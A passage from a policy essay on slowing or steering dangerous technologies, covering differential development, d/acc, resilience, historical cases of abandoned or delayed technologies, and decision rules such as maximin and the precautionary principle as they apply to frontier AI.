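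Forecasts are harder still when protection and danger depend on the same research. A program that recognised dangerous gene sequences could help DNA suppliers reject suspicious orders, but it could also help an attacker decide what to order. If a project brings protection forward by 12 months and the danger forward by 9, it shortens the unprotected period by 3 months, but if it brings the danger forward by 15, it lengthens that period by 3 months. Nielsen thinks some research on AI safety has plausibly sped up progress towards superintelligence in this way.

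Some defences also cannot be developed before the danger appears. Vaccine developers, for example, usually need to know something about a pathogen before they can make a vaccine against it. The best alternative may be a general defence, such as a vaccine against a whole family of viruses.

### Commercial pressure and the case for bans

Markets supply protection well when customers can see a danger and bear it themselves. The de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet airliner, never recovered its reputation after several crashes, and rival manufacturers quickly learned to build safer jets. Nielsen calls this a safety loop. It works badly when harm falls on other people, builds up slowly or is hard to measure. A network of sensors that detected new diseases might be worth $10 billion to a country and cost $1 billion, but no company would build it if it could charge users only $500 million.

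Public money can fill such gaps. Sandberg thinks the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each probably brought its technology forward by a decade or more. But he considers them poor models because each took a noticeable share of a superpower's budget during an arms race. He is more hopeful about neglected fields, where a small grant can make a large difference.

Speeding up a protective technology also requires less agreement than stopping a dangerous one. If five funders each have a 30% chance of recognising that a project is worthwhile, there is an 83% chance that at least one supports it. If five laboratories each have a 90% chance of leaving a dangerous experiment alone, there is only a 59% chance that all of them do. Sandberg counts this in favour of differential development. But one mistaken funder can also speed up a technology that all the others rightly consider dangerous.

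Bostrom gave bans little weight in his 2002 paper because they get broken, and for some technologies a single breach could be fatal. Nielsen thinks this is too dismissive. He compares bans to house locks, which are worth having even though they won't stop a determined burglar. He suggests that public opposition to nuclear power has stopped or greatly delayed certain kinds of reactor, without any law against them, by making them too expensive to develop. He also points to the Dutch company ASML, which has a near monopoly on the most advanced machines for printing computer chips. The United States has used this monopoly to restrict China's access to the machines, and Nielsen thinks copying them might take well over a decade.

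Differential development strengthens Nielsen's case, because a ban then has to last only until the protection is ready. The 2026 proposals to slow AI while safety research catches up rely on the same reasoning.

Acting early may matter in commercial markets too. Drago wants AI that assists workers to come before AI that replaces them. He argues that workers are the natural customers for assistive tools, and that if too many of them lose their incomes first, the tools may never become competitive. If he is right, his preferred order could become impossible even though both kinds of AI remained technically feasible.

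### Defensive accelerationism

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, proposed a version of differential development that tries to avoid central control. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he agrees with enthusiasts that delaying technology by even a decade is extremely harmful, but argues that its direction also matters and that the pursuit of profit will not by itself lead to the right one. He also reports asking people online whether they would rather see a technology too dangerous for general use monopolised or delayed by ten years. Large majorities chose delay, whoever the monopolist would be. The respondents were not a representative sample, but their answers show why he looked for protection that does not concentrate power.

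Buterin calls his proposal d/acc, for defensive (or decentralised, or differential) acceleration. It favours technologies that make defence easier than attack and that spread power widely. Its four main areas are physical defence, protection against disease, computer security and defence against misinformation. His reasoning is partly historical. He thinks free and democratic government does better in places that are easy to defend, such as mountainous Switzerland. A later essay, *d/acc* (2025), lists signs of progress, including open-source vaccines, growing interest in cleaner indoor air, and Community Notes, a system in which users of a social network add corrections to misleading posts.

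Cleaning the air is an example of such a defence, and it could work without police or surveillance. If each person infected with an engineered virus passes it to 2.5 others, the outbreak grows. If filters and better ventilation prevent two-thirds of those infections, each person infects about 0.8 others and the outbreak dies out, even if nobody identifies the attacker, whereas Bostrom's preventive policing would have to find the attacker beforehand. But air filters protect people who have not paid for them, so private buyers will probably install too few, and reaching two-thirds may require public funding or building regulations.

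According to the essay *Beyond Defensive Technology*, d/acc emphasises speeding up defence more than slowing down offence, whereas Bostrom stressed both. The essay's main objection is that defensive technology protects whatever already exists, good or bad. For example, methods for making AI systems harder to trick into misbehaving protect the public from criminals, but a dictator could use them to build surveillance systems that dissidents can't get around. A country with better bunkers might also be more willing to start a war.

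Decentralisation makes slowing a technology harder. *Thinking Out Loud*, a forum post on safety technologies, argues that the tension between safety and decentralisation grows with the size of the danger, and observes that attempts to slow AI rely on large, powerful institutions. Defence has worked well mainly against problems that left time to respond, such as smog, acid rain and the hole in the ozone layer. That record is less reassuring for a technology whose first failure could leave no chance to respond. Buterin himself considers AI fundamentally different from other technologies and thinks it needs unusual care.

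### Institutional reform and resilience

Nielsen points out that differential development assumes the cure for technology is more technology, which tends to shift power towards the people who build it. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, give priority to institutions instead. They consider AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of society's transformation will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's abilities. Two of them made a similar argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which compared AI to electricity and the internet.

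Kapoor and colleagues criticise two opposing camps. The first expects superintelligence to overcome every obstacle. They place many heads of AI companies in this camp, along with some of the industry's strongest critics, who see slowing AI's progress as the main way to keep people safe. The second camp treats existing professions and rules as fixed and tries to limit AI to what fits them. In medicine, the first camp predicts that AI will soon cure nearly all diseases, and the second replies that clinical trials will still take years. Kapoor and colleagues accept this but ask how regulators could speed up trials without making them less safe.

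This position is closer to differential development than it may seem. Sandbrink and colleagues saw merit in defining technology to include methods and principles for designing institutions. Under that definition, a faster way to test vaccines could count as a protective technology, and a reformer could try to have it ready before the next engineered virus.

Kapoor and colleagues also call resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, the most neglected defence against the risks of AI. They expect powerful models to remain widely available, so they do not think society can rely only on making models safe or keeping them from attackers. If attackers target a power grid ten times a year, one attack in five succeeds, and each success cuts off the power for five days, the power is out for ten days a year. Restoring it twice as fast would reduce that to five days, as would preventing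 half the attacks.

Faster repairs would also help after a storm or a software fault. A city can prepare for a long power cut without knowing what will cause it, so resilience depends less on forecasting than differential development does and suffers less from the Collingridge dilemma. But resilience can't replace prevention when a catastrophe might leave nobody to recover, so stronger power grids will not reassure someone who thinks superintelligence could kill everyone.

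The position also depends on institutions changing fast enough. Kapoor and colleagues argue that AI still struggles with open-ended work, citing research papers by leading AI agents that expert reviewers firmly rejected. They plan to repeat the test with newer models, and a different result would suggest that institutions have less time to adapt. They accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but object when preserving the status quo becomes a goal in itself. If a hospital needs five years to learn to work safely without its computers, and AI that can disable them is two years away, even someone who puts resilience first has a reason to want that AI delayed.

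## What the record of abandoned and delayed technologies shows

Anyone who wants a technology delayed has to believe that people can delay it. A historical case is good evidence for this belief if people had strong reasons to want a technology, could have pursued it, and held back anyway. The absence of gunpowder-powered cars is not evidence of restraint, because nobody wants them.

### Two collections of cases

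Maas, who works on AI governance, has gathered about 160 candidate cases of technologies that people delayed, limited or abandoned. In some cases a single actor chose restraint, in some several actors agreed to it, and in others outsiders imposed it. Maas rates each case's relevance to AI and the strength of the restraint, but calls the ratings subjective and warns that many cases need much more study.

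*Paths Untaken* (Maas, 2022), an essay on the legal website Verfassungsblog, gives some examples of abandoned technologies. States abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they started or considered. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up "death dust", a radiological weapon. The physicist Edward Teller's plan for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima never got past the design stage.

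Some of these cases don't involve a strong temptation. Teller's bomb would have been very hard to deliver and had no obvious target. Weavers did without the flying shuttle for five thousand years because nobody had thought of it. The essay suggests that electric cars lost ground after the 1900s because buyers thought petrol cars were more masculine, but early electric cars also had a short range because of their batteries. The 160 entries on the list are better treated as leads to investigate than as proven cases.

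AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, uses a narrower test. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which someone might have expected to capture substantial value from a technology, but gave it up because of harms that would not have affected them directly. The researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking other people and searching the literature, then work through a set list of questions about each. They have investigated three cases. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives these estimates of the value forgone:

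| Technology | Who held back | Value forgone |
|---|---|---|
| Solar geoengineering | Global organisations and large countries | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century |
| Nuclear power | Some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year |
| Vaccine challenge trials | Drug companies and ethics boards | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives in the Covid-19 pandemic |

Neither collection shows how often people resist tempting technologies, because the researchers in both projects looked for cases of restraint and nobody has counted how many comparable temptations people faced. If all of Maas's cases were genuine, people would have resisted half of the temptations if there had been 320, but only 1% if there had been 16,000.

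Maas points out that abandoned projects leave few traces. Historians write about the weapons that states built and the treaties that failed, but pay little attention to weapons that nobody built. People may also assume in hindsight that an abandoned technology could never have worked. For both reasons, the true number of cases may be higher than the list suggests. But poor records can also make a technical failure look like a moral choice, so the list may include some cases that don't belong on it.

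### Solar geoengineering

Aircraft could cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. *Planetary Power* (Lazard, 2026) reports that temperatures could start to fall within months, though nobody can predict the effects on rainfall in each region. *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a series of case studies by AI Impacts, gives an estimated direct cost of only $1–10 billion a year. The idea dates from 1974, and no country has tried it.

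The restraint began with scientists, who treated the subject as taboo and published only one or two papers a year on it. In 2006 the Nobel Prize-winning chemist Paul Crutzen broke the taboo, and by 2009 researchers were publishing more than 50 papers a year. Opponents then concentrated on outdoor experiments. SRM360's *Outdoor SRM Experiments* describes three that never went ahead or soon stopped:

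- In 2012 a British team cancelled a plan to spray water from a balloon a kilometre up. Campaigners had opposed it, but the deciding factor was the discovery that two of the researchers held a related patent.
- A Harvard team planned to launch a balloon from Sweden in 2021 and release particles from it. The Swedish government called off the flight, perhaps partly because the Indigenous Saami Council objected, and Harvard gave up the project in 2024.
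- In 2024 the city council of Alameda, California, halted a test that sprayed sea salt from an old aircraft carrier. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer*, the council had not known of the project until it appeared in *The New York Times*.

These cancellations helped keep governments from using the technology. Governments are unwilling to deploy it without outdoor safety tests, and one reason opponents give for blocking the tests is that nobody has shown the technology to be safe.

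The estimate of trillions of dollars exaggerates the temptation for any one country because it counts benefits to the whole world. AI Impacts puts the net gain to a large country acting alone at around $10 billion a year, between a hundredth and a thousandth of the global figure. That country might also be blamed for any later drought. By holding back, its government would give up a moderate gain that came with serious diplomatic risks.

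This restraint is now weakening. Young (2026), in *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*, reports that the start-up Stardust wants governments as its customers. Its chief executive said in DW's *Why scientists warn of privately funded geoengineering* (2026) that the company would not run outdoor tests for now, but SRM360's tracker *Outdoor Experiments* lists it as having apparently run some already. Another start-up, Make Sunsets, has released 213 balloons of sulphur dioxide. These are too few to affect the climate, but its releases led Mexico to ban the practice. No treaty specifically regulates solar geoengineering.

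Public funding is growing too. The British research agency ARIA is spending £56.8 million on the subject and funds five outdoor experiments. According to ARIA's *Exploring Climate Cooling*, only one has begun. It pumps seawater over Arctic sea ice to thicken it. A planned stratospheric experiment will keep its mineral samples in a container and release nothing.

In October 2026, more than 250 people attended a summit on climate intervention in Reykjavik. Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) contrasts this with the hundreds of researchers who had called for an end to public funding of such research a few years earlier. The taboo held back research for about thirty years until a single prestigious scientist broke it.

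### Nuclear power

Nuclear power is a better test, because countries that refused it could see it working next door. France gets about 70% of its electricity from nuclear power. Italy had four reactors, but turned against them in a 1987 referendum, the year after the Chernobyl disaster, and had closed them all by 1990. A later government called this a terrible mistake that had cost the country over €50 billion, and planned new reactors. In 2011, after the accident at Fukushima in Japan, 94% of voters rejected the plan.

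Germany decided after Fukushima to close its remaining nuclear plants, and shut the last of them in April 2023. According to a study cited by AI Impacts, closing about half of Germany's plants added $1.6 billion a year in operating costs and $1.8 billion a year in climate damage, and caused 1,100 more deaths a year from air pollution. The closures also avoided nuclear waste and accident risks worth about $0.2 billion a year.

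The United States never banned nuclear power, but its safety regulator kept adding requirements, sometimes for plants already under construction. Reactors started in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those started in the 1960s, and companies almost stopped building them. AI Impacts is unsure whether activists intended this or the regulator had no incentive to keep costs down.

To estimate what the country gave up, AI Impacts supposes that better regulation had made nuclear power $20 per megawatt-hour cheaper than coal, and that nuclear had replaced coal for a fifth of American electricity, or about 800 million megawatt-hours a year. This would save $16 billion a year, and the cleaner air would prevent about 20,000 deaths. If nuclear power replaced natural gas instead, the direct saving would almost disappear and the cleaner air would prevent about 2,000 deaths.

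The Mechanize founders dismissed nuclear power as evidence because coal and gas are good substitutes for it. The financial estimate supports their claim for gas in the United States, but gas kills thousands more people a year than nuclear power would, so it is not an equally good substitute. Italy had an even closer substitute in electricity imported from its neighbours' nuclear plants, so its voters gave up reactors at home more than nuclear power itself.

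Italy is now ending its refusal of nuclear power. In September 2026 its Senate voted 81 to 51 to give final approval to a law that prepares for new reactors (Zampano, *40 years after Chernobyl, Italy greenlights a return to nuclear energy*, 2026). The law does not authorise any reactor, and construction is still years away. In Germany, former plant managers have urged the government to reopen closed plants (World Nuclear News, *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants*, 2026). Heatmap News' *Europe’s Tilt Back Toward Nuclear Is Almost Complete* (2026) treats Germany as the main open question.

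Italy has delayed nuclear power for almost forty years. A determinist could point out that this is only a delay, but one that long would be a great success for someone who wanted time to develop protection against a dangerous technology. The refusals also affected the technology itself. Until about 1970, building more plants had made each new one cheaper. When construction slowed, engineers lost the chance to learn from it, and nuclear power stayed expensive.

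### Human challenge trials

In an ordinary vaccine trial, researchers vaccinate thousands of people and wait to see who catches the disease. In a human challenge trial, they deliberately infect a few volunteers, which is much quicker. Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* cites an estimate that such trials could have brought forward the licensing of Covid-19 vaccines by one to eight months. Each month gained would have saved about 720,000 years of life.

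Researchers proposed challenge trials in March 2020, but a British team infected the first volunteers only about a year later, after regulators had approved several vaccines. AI Impacts attributes much of this caution to the incentives of regulators and ethics boards. According to its 2023 summary of the three case studies, *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, officials are blamed if they approve something that goes wrong, but they get little credit if it goes well and no blame for refusing something good.

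The ethics boards caused only part of the delay, because researchers also had to manufacture a suitable strain of the virus, find a safe dose and prepare isolation rooms. AI Impacts' figures for the lives at stake range from "many thousands" in the summary to as many as a million in the list of cases. The restraint applied to one use of an established method. Researchers ran at least 60 challenge trials for other diseases between 1970 and 2018, and a December 2025 editorial was titled *Human challenge trials have never been more popular*.

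The drug companies also had less to gain than the public. AI Impacts doubts that Pfizer or Moderna would have earned much more by selling their vaccines two months earlier, since demand was not changing that quickly. Much of the benefit of nuclear power is cleaner air, which electricity companies cannot sell. AI Impacts says the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show strong resistance to temptation is that it is unclear who could have captured the value. Society gave up a great deal in all three cases, but the people who made the decisions may have given up much less.

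### Blinding lasers and biological weapons

A state that decides whether to develop a weapon also expects to get most of the benefit. In the early 1990s several countries were developing lasers that could permanently blind soldiers at long range, and by 1995 a Chinese manufacturer was offering one for sale. That October, governments adopted a protocol banning laser weapons designed to cause permanent blindness, and it came into force in 1998. The Red Cross noted at the time that this was the first ban since 1868 on a militarily useful weapon that nobody had yet used in battle.

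More than a hundred states have joined the protocol, and Sandberg finds that interest in blinding lasers appears low. He adds that some states have developed lasers that dazzle people or disable sensors, which may partly get round the ban. Armies gave up little, since they could already shoot the soldiers they would have blinded, and their own troops would have been at risk if the weapons had spread.

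Biological weapons were the main precedent for Bill Joy's proposal to relinquish dangerous technologies. President Richard Nixon ended the American programme in 1969. His officials considered the weapons unreliable and thought nuclear weapons made them unnecessary. They also did not want to show poorer countries how to build a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and stockpiling such weapons, opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. It did not provide for routine inspections.

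The Soviet Union helped sponsor the convention and then secretly expanded its own programme. Tens of thousands of people worked on anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases, many of them in institutes that claimed to do civilian research. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it existed.

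The Soviet Union signed the same treaty as the United States but still wanted biological weapons, and it broke the ban for about 17 years without anyone being able to prove it. The United States no longer wanted the weapons, so Nixon's decision is weak evidence that a state will give up a weapon it considers valuable. The United States rejected a draft agreement on inspections in 2001, and the talks collapsed. Sandberg nevertheless thinks the taboo has helped to limit the spread of biological weapons, at least for now.

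### The 1949 advice against the hydrogen bomb

In October 1949, the Soviet Union had just tested its first atomic bomb, and American officials were considering an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times as powerful. Rotblat had acted alone when he left the atomic bomb project, but this time the General Advisory Committee of the Atomic Energy Commission, chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, unanimously advised against the effort.

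In 1949, six members of the US Atomic Energy Commission's General Advisory Committee wanted the United States never to build the hydrogen bomb, and thought its atomic bombs would be enough to deter an attack. Two other members, the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called the hydrogen bomb "an evil thing considered in any light" and proposed inviting other countries to pledge not to develop it. They thought a country that broke the pledge would probably have to test the bomb, and that others could detect the test from a distance.

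President Harry Truman decided to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb three months later, after his advisers told him that the Soviet Union could build one too. The United States tested its first full-scale hydrogen bomb in 1952. The Soviet Union tested a smaller device in 1953 and one similar in design to the American bomb in 1955.

Soviet physicists had begun work on the hydrogen bomb before Truman's decision, so American restraint alone would probably not have prevented it. Nobody knows whether the pledge would have worked, because the United States never proposed it. The weapons physicist Herbert York later argued that the United States could safely have waited, since it had far more atomic bombs than the Soviet Union and could have caught up quickly. If York was right, Truman's advisers had shown that the Soviet Union could build the weapon without showing that the United States had to build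 it first.

### Gene editing and mirror-image bacteria

In 2015 the organisers of an international summit on gene editing declared that it would be irresponsible to create babies with edited genes until researchers had settled questions of safety and society broadly agreed. Children born this way can pass the changes on to their descendants. Three years later the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls to make them resistant to HIV. A third child with edited genes was born afterwards. Scientists around the world condemned him, a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and China later made it a crime to implant edited embryos.

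One scientist with a small team was enough to break this taboo, but no rush of imitators followed. The taboo and the law may both have helped discourage others. In the United States, Congress has repeatedly barred the drug regulator from considering applications for such trials. Demand was also weak, because most couples who risk passing on a genetic disease can already test their embryos and choose a healthy one.

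Demand for embryo editing may grow if it becomes safer or promises to improve healthy children. In 2025 at least two American start-ups announced plans to work on it, and one of them, Preventive, had raised about $30 million. The same year, three scientific and industry bodies called for a ten-year moratorium.

Mirror-image bacteria are a rare case in which scientists have asked for restraint before anyone could make the technology. Many molecules of life can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves, but occur in nature in only one. A bacterium built from the opposite forms might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants, as well as the viruses that normally limit bacterial populations. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that such organisms could cause deadly infections on an unprecedented scale. They recommended that nobody create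 them and that funders not support attempts to do so. Some of the signatories had been working towards mirror-image cells.

Here too, refusal gives up fairly little, because chemists can make individual mirror-image molecules, which may be useful as medicines, without creating a living organism. The scientists also thought that anyone would need at least ten years to build a mirror-image bacterium, so this restraint won't really be tested until a laboratory can make one.

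### Conditions that favour restraint

Sandberg compared a wider range of bans and concludes that they can work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities or has an obvious use, when few people want it, or when there is a single point of decision and enforcement. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply in places that are hard to monitor, when the incentives are strong, or when many parties are involved. AI Impacts adds that small scientific communities can make a subject unacceptable before an industry grows up around it.

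Online gambling shows the value of enforcing a ban at a single point. In 2006 the US Congress passed a law that stopped banks and card companies from processing payments to gambling sites but did not target gamblers. Some people got round it, but no large industry aimed at Americans developed. None of the bans Sandberg examined was completely effective. He also observes that bans deter researchers and businesses more than criminals, because researchers need funding and prestige and businesses fear lawsuits.

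The next table applies these conditions to seven of the cases. The entries are judgements, and "partly" covers a good deal of disagreement.

| Case | Large, visible facilities | Weak demand | Few decision-makers | Scientific taboo | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar geoengineering | Yes, if deployed | Partly | No | Until 2006 | No large-scale use; research growing |
| Nuclear power in Italy | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | No reactors since 1990; policy now reversing |
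| Covid-19 challenge trials | No | Yes, among companies | Yes | Yes | About a year's delay |
| Blinding lasers | No | Yes | No | No | Ban has largely held |
| Biological weapons | No | In some states | No | Partly | Major secret violation |
| Heritable gene editing | No | Yes | No | Yes | One known violator |
| Hydrogen bomb | Yes | No | Yes | No | Refusal failed in three months |

Weak demand seems to matter most to whether restraint holds. The hydrogen bomb required enormous facilities and only two governments could have built it soon, but the attempt at restraint failed at once because both wanted it. The ban on blinding lasers has largely held, although almost any modern army could have bought them. Seven cases are too few to prove a rule, however. It is also easy to decide afterwards that people never wanted what they gave up, so it is fairer to judge demand by what they said and spent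 at the time.

Demand can also change. Many of the states that abandoned nuclear weapons programmes had at first wanted the bomb. The United States was able to persuade South Korea and Taiwan to stop in the 1970s and 1980s partly because both depended on it for their security. Sandberg thinks that political pressure has done more than legal restrictions to keep nuclear weapons from spreading. But this kind of restraint required a powerful state that kept its own nuclear weapons, so it is a poor model for a technology that nobody should have.

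### Which conditions hold for frontier AI

Developers of the most capable AI systems currently need huge data centres and chips that very few companies can make. The data centres are easy to see, but their purpose may not be obvious. AI Impacts points out that inspectors would soon recognise a nuclear power station under construction, but might struggle to tell whether a data centre is training an AI system or updating a search engine.

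The field also has few decision-makers, since a handful of companies in two countries lead it. This makes an agreement easier to reach than one on gene editing, where thousands of laboratories have the necessary skills. But the hydrogen bomb had even fewer decision-makers and was still built.

Demand is the greatest obstacle to stopping AI development. AI Impacts expected companies to capture the value of AI more easily than the value of nuclear power or geoengineering. The Verfassungsblog essay adds that some abandoned technologies needed many years of work before they could earn anything, and that this is less true of AI. Developers can sell each improved model and use the money to build the next. A government that tried to stop them would be taking away products that people already use, which is harder than refusing to fund an aircraft that has never flown.

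A taboo on AI itself is no longer realistic because too many people have built their careers on it. AI Impacts sees more hope in a norm against breaking safety rules. Opening a nuclear reactor without a licence would disgrace a company, and training a dangerous model in defiance of regulators could come to do the same. Such a norm would need clear rules, which are hard to write because AI is difficult to define. The employees who signed the 2026 letter on pacing AI might help establish the norm, but they asked for tools to slow AI development and did not refuse to work on it.

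Limits on deployment may also slow AI less than they slowed nuclear power. Engineers learned to build cheaper reactors mainly by building reactors, but AI developers can improve a system without releasing it. AI Impacts is very unsure how much a ban on deployment would slow the dangerous kinds of progress.

On these conditions, frontier AI looks more like the hydrogen bomb in 1949 than like any of the successful cases. Restraint could be easier with AI, though, because an uncontrollable superintelligence would threaten its developer too, while a hydrogen bomb mainly threatened its owner's enemies. Governments that believed in this danger would want superintelligence less.

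But restraint might also have to be more complete than it was in the past. Suppose 20 countries could each build a technology, and each independently has a 90% chance of refusing. On average, two of them build it. If the technology is nuclear power, where twice as many plants bring roughly twice the danger, the refusals remove about 90% of the danger. But if the technology is AI, and a single system anywhere could cause a global catastrophe, the danger depends on the chance that at least one country builds it, which is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%.

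## How to choose when the probabilities are unknown

A government that could stop a dangerous technology would still have to decide whether it should, usually under deep uncertainty, with no agreed probabilities. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for such cases, and people who agree about every possible outcome may choose differently because they follow different rules.

### One decision under several rules

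Suppose a government can build a technology now, delay it for some years, or never build it. The technology may be benign or dangerous, or people may need it to avert another disaster, such as a pandemic. The payoffs below are invented.

| Option | Benign | Dangerous | Needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 100 | −1,000 | 100 |
| Delay | 80 | −200 | −100 |
| Never | 0 | 0 | −1,000 |

If the technology is benign, a delay only postpones the benefits. If it is dangerous, researchers use the delay to remove most of the danger. If people need it to stop another disaster, it arrives after that disaster has done some harm.

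The maximin rule is to pick the option with the best worst case. The worst cases are −1,000 for building now, −200 for delay and −1,000 for never building, so maximin favours delay. The rule requires no probabilities, but it ignores everything except the worst outcomes. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, one option yields 7 or 6 and another yields 15 or 5. Maximin favours the first, which means giving up a possible gain of eight points to avoid a possible loss of one.

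The minimax regret rule takes some account of missed benefits. An option's regret is the difference between what it yields and the most that any option would have yielded in the same circumstances. The rule is to pick the option whose largest regret is smallest.

| Option | Regret if benign | Regret if dangerous | Regret if needed | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
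| Delay | 20 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Never | 100 | 0 | 1,100 | 1,100 |

Here minimax regret also favours delay, but it can conflict with maximin. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson imagined a lake that is dying for unknown reasons. Adding iron acetate might save it, but would do some harm to animals that drink the water. Suppose the death of the lake counts as −12 and the harm to animals as −5. The treatment may save the lake, the lake may recover without it, or the lake may die in any case. In these three cases, treating the lake yields −5, −5 and −17, and doing nothing yields −12, 0 and −12. Maximin favours doing nothing, because its worst outcome is −12, compared with −17 for the treatment. Minimax regret favours the treatment, because its largest regret is 5, compared with 7 for doing nothing.

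Both rules are very sensitive to which possibilities people include. Suppose the government overlooks the other disaster and so leaves out the "needed" column. Never building then has a worst case of 0 and a largest regret of 100, which makes it the best choice under both rules. If the government instead leaves out the "dangerous" column, building now is best under both, though none of the remaining payoffs has changed. An opponent of a technology can therefore make refusal look cautious by leaving out the disasters the technology might prevent, and an enthusiast can make building look cautious by leaving out the disasters it might cause.

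Expected value is less sensitive to which outcomes are listed, because it multiplies each payoff by its probability, so an unlikely disaster counts for less. But calculating it requires probabilities that people don't have.

| Chance of benign, dangerous, needed | Build now | Delay | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 5%, 5% | 45 | 57 | −50 |
| 98%, 1%, 1% | 89 | 75.4 | −10 |

Rough estimates may be enough. If the technology is as likely to be dangerous as to be needed, delay has the highest expected value whenever each chance is above 1 in 32 (about 3%). People who disagree about whether the chance is 5% or 20% can therefore agree on delay. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, recommends similar reasoning when regulators know only a range. If a regulation costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, it is worth adopting wherever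 the benefits fall in that range.

If the estimates run from 1% to 20%, this method gives no answer. Some theorists would then treat all the listed possibilities as equally likely, which favours delay. Sunstein calls this arbitrary, because having no evidence about the probabilities is no reason to think them equal. The result also depends on how the possibilities are divided. With no new evidence, the government could list five separate ways for the technology to be dangerous, each with the same payoffs. If it then gave all seven possibilities equal weight, never building would come out slightly ahead of delay (−143 against −146).

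Another rule, α-maxmin, gives the worst case a weight of α and the best case a weight of 1 − α. Building now scores 100 − 1,100α and delay scores 80 − 280α, so building wins only if α is below about 2.4%. Legal Planet's *Cost Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) includes this rule among the techniques that regulators might consider. It also recommends that regulators explain how they chose their scenarios, which is sensible because the result depends so much on that choice.

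### The precautionary principle

In politics, people who want caution usually appeal to the precautionary principle, often summarised as "better safe than sorry". Its supporters point to substances such as asbestos, which governments were slow to restrict because nobody had yet proved the harm.

The precautionary principle has many versions. Under the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The Wingspread Statement, which about 35 scientists, lawyers, officials and environmentalists wrote in 1998, is stronger. It calls for precautions even where cause and effect are not fully established, and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. Klotz's case for caution about AGI rests partly on the principle.

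Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects that strong versions of the principle forbid every option, including doing nothing. In the table, building now and never building could each lead to a loss of 1,000, and delay could lead to a loss of 200. A rule against anything that might do serious harm therefore rules out all three. Hans Jonas's rule faces the same difficulty.

Sunstein argues that so many people think the principle tells them what to do because they see only some of the risks. People dislike losses more than they like equal gains, so the harm a new technology might do bothers them more than the benefits they would miss. Many also assume that nature is benign and that danger comes mainly from human interference. And they worry more about dangers that come easily to mind, such as plane crashes, than about others, such as heat waves. These habits lead people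 to leave columns out of the table without noticing. Regulators do this too, because a ban's harmful side effects may be spread across the economy, where nobody is looking for them.

Defenders reply that this objection applies to a version few of them hold. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most versions apply only to severe dangers, and the harms from regulating and not regulating usually differ greatly. This is a good reply for many chemicals, where a ban means using a slightly more expensive substitute. It is weaker for transformative technologies, because either using or forgoing them might be catastrophic.

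Companies and governments have often used the lack of proof as an excuse for inaction, so even the weak version of the precautionary principle in the Rio Declaration excludes an argument that people do make. This counts against the complaint that weak versions are trivial because nobody demands complete proof before taking precautions.

### Gardiner's and Steel's repairs

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried in 2006 to save the principle by limiting when it applies. He imagined a choice between two options. One brings either $100 or being shot, and the other brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If nobody knows the odds, it seems reasonable to follow maximin and take the second. Adapting conditions that John Rawls had proposed for choosing principles of justice, Gardiner would use maximin only when:

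- people have no reliable probabilities
- they care little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees
- the options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable results
- the threats are realistic

Buying insurance fits these conditions, and Gardiner thought that acting on climate change did too. A transformative technology may not fit them. If the government in the table ignores the "needed" column, never building guarantees 0 but gives up a possible gain of 100. People may not mind if the 100 stands for slightly cheaper goods, but many will mind very much if it stands for a cure for ageing. Once the "needed" column is included again, never building no longer guarantees an acceptable outcome, and even delay could lead to a loss of 200.

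Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, objects that Gardiner's conditions make the decision too easy. Nearly every rule favours a precaution that costs almost nothing and is sure to prevent a catastrophe, so such cases do not show which rule to follow when precautions are expensive. *There is no core to precaution* goes further and denies that any one rule can capture what precaution involves. It offers navigation as a better model, since navigators rely on various precautionary practices that nobody can rank from weak to strong.

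In 2024, Sunstein is more sympathetic to Gardiner than this might suggest. He rejects economists' common complaint that maximin makes sense only for someone with an infinite dislike of risk, because it assumes that people have probabilities to act on. His own objection is that maximin can cost too much. A society that faces a thousand possible catastrophes of unknown probability, along with many likely but lesser harms, might spend so much on eliminating even a few of the catastrophes that it had nothing left to deal with a serious harm that was 90% likely. He concludes that maximin is most reasonable when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's and choosing the safer one sacrifices little. Where the worst cases are similar, he would look at the best cases, since a new technology may bring what he calls miracles.

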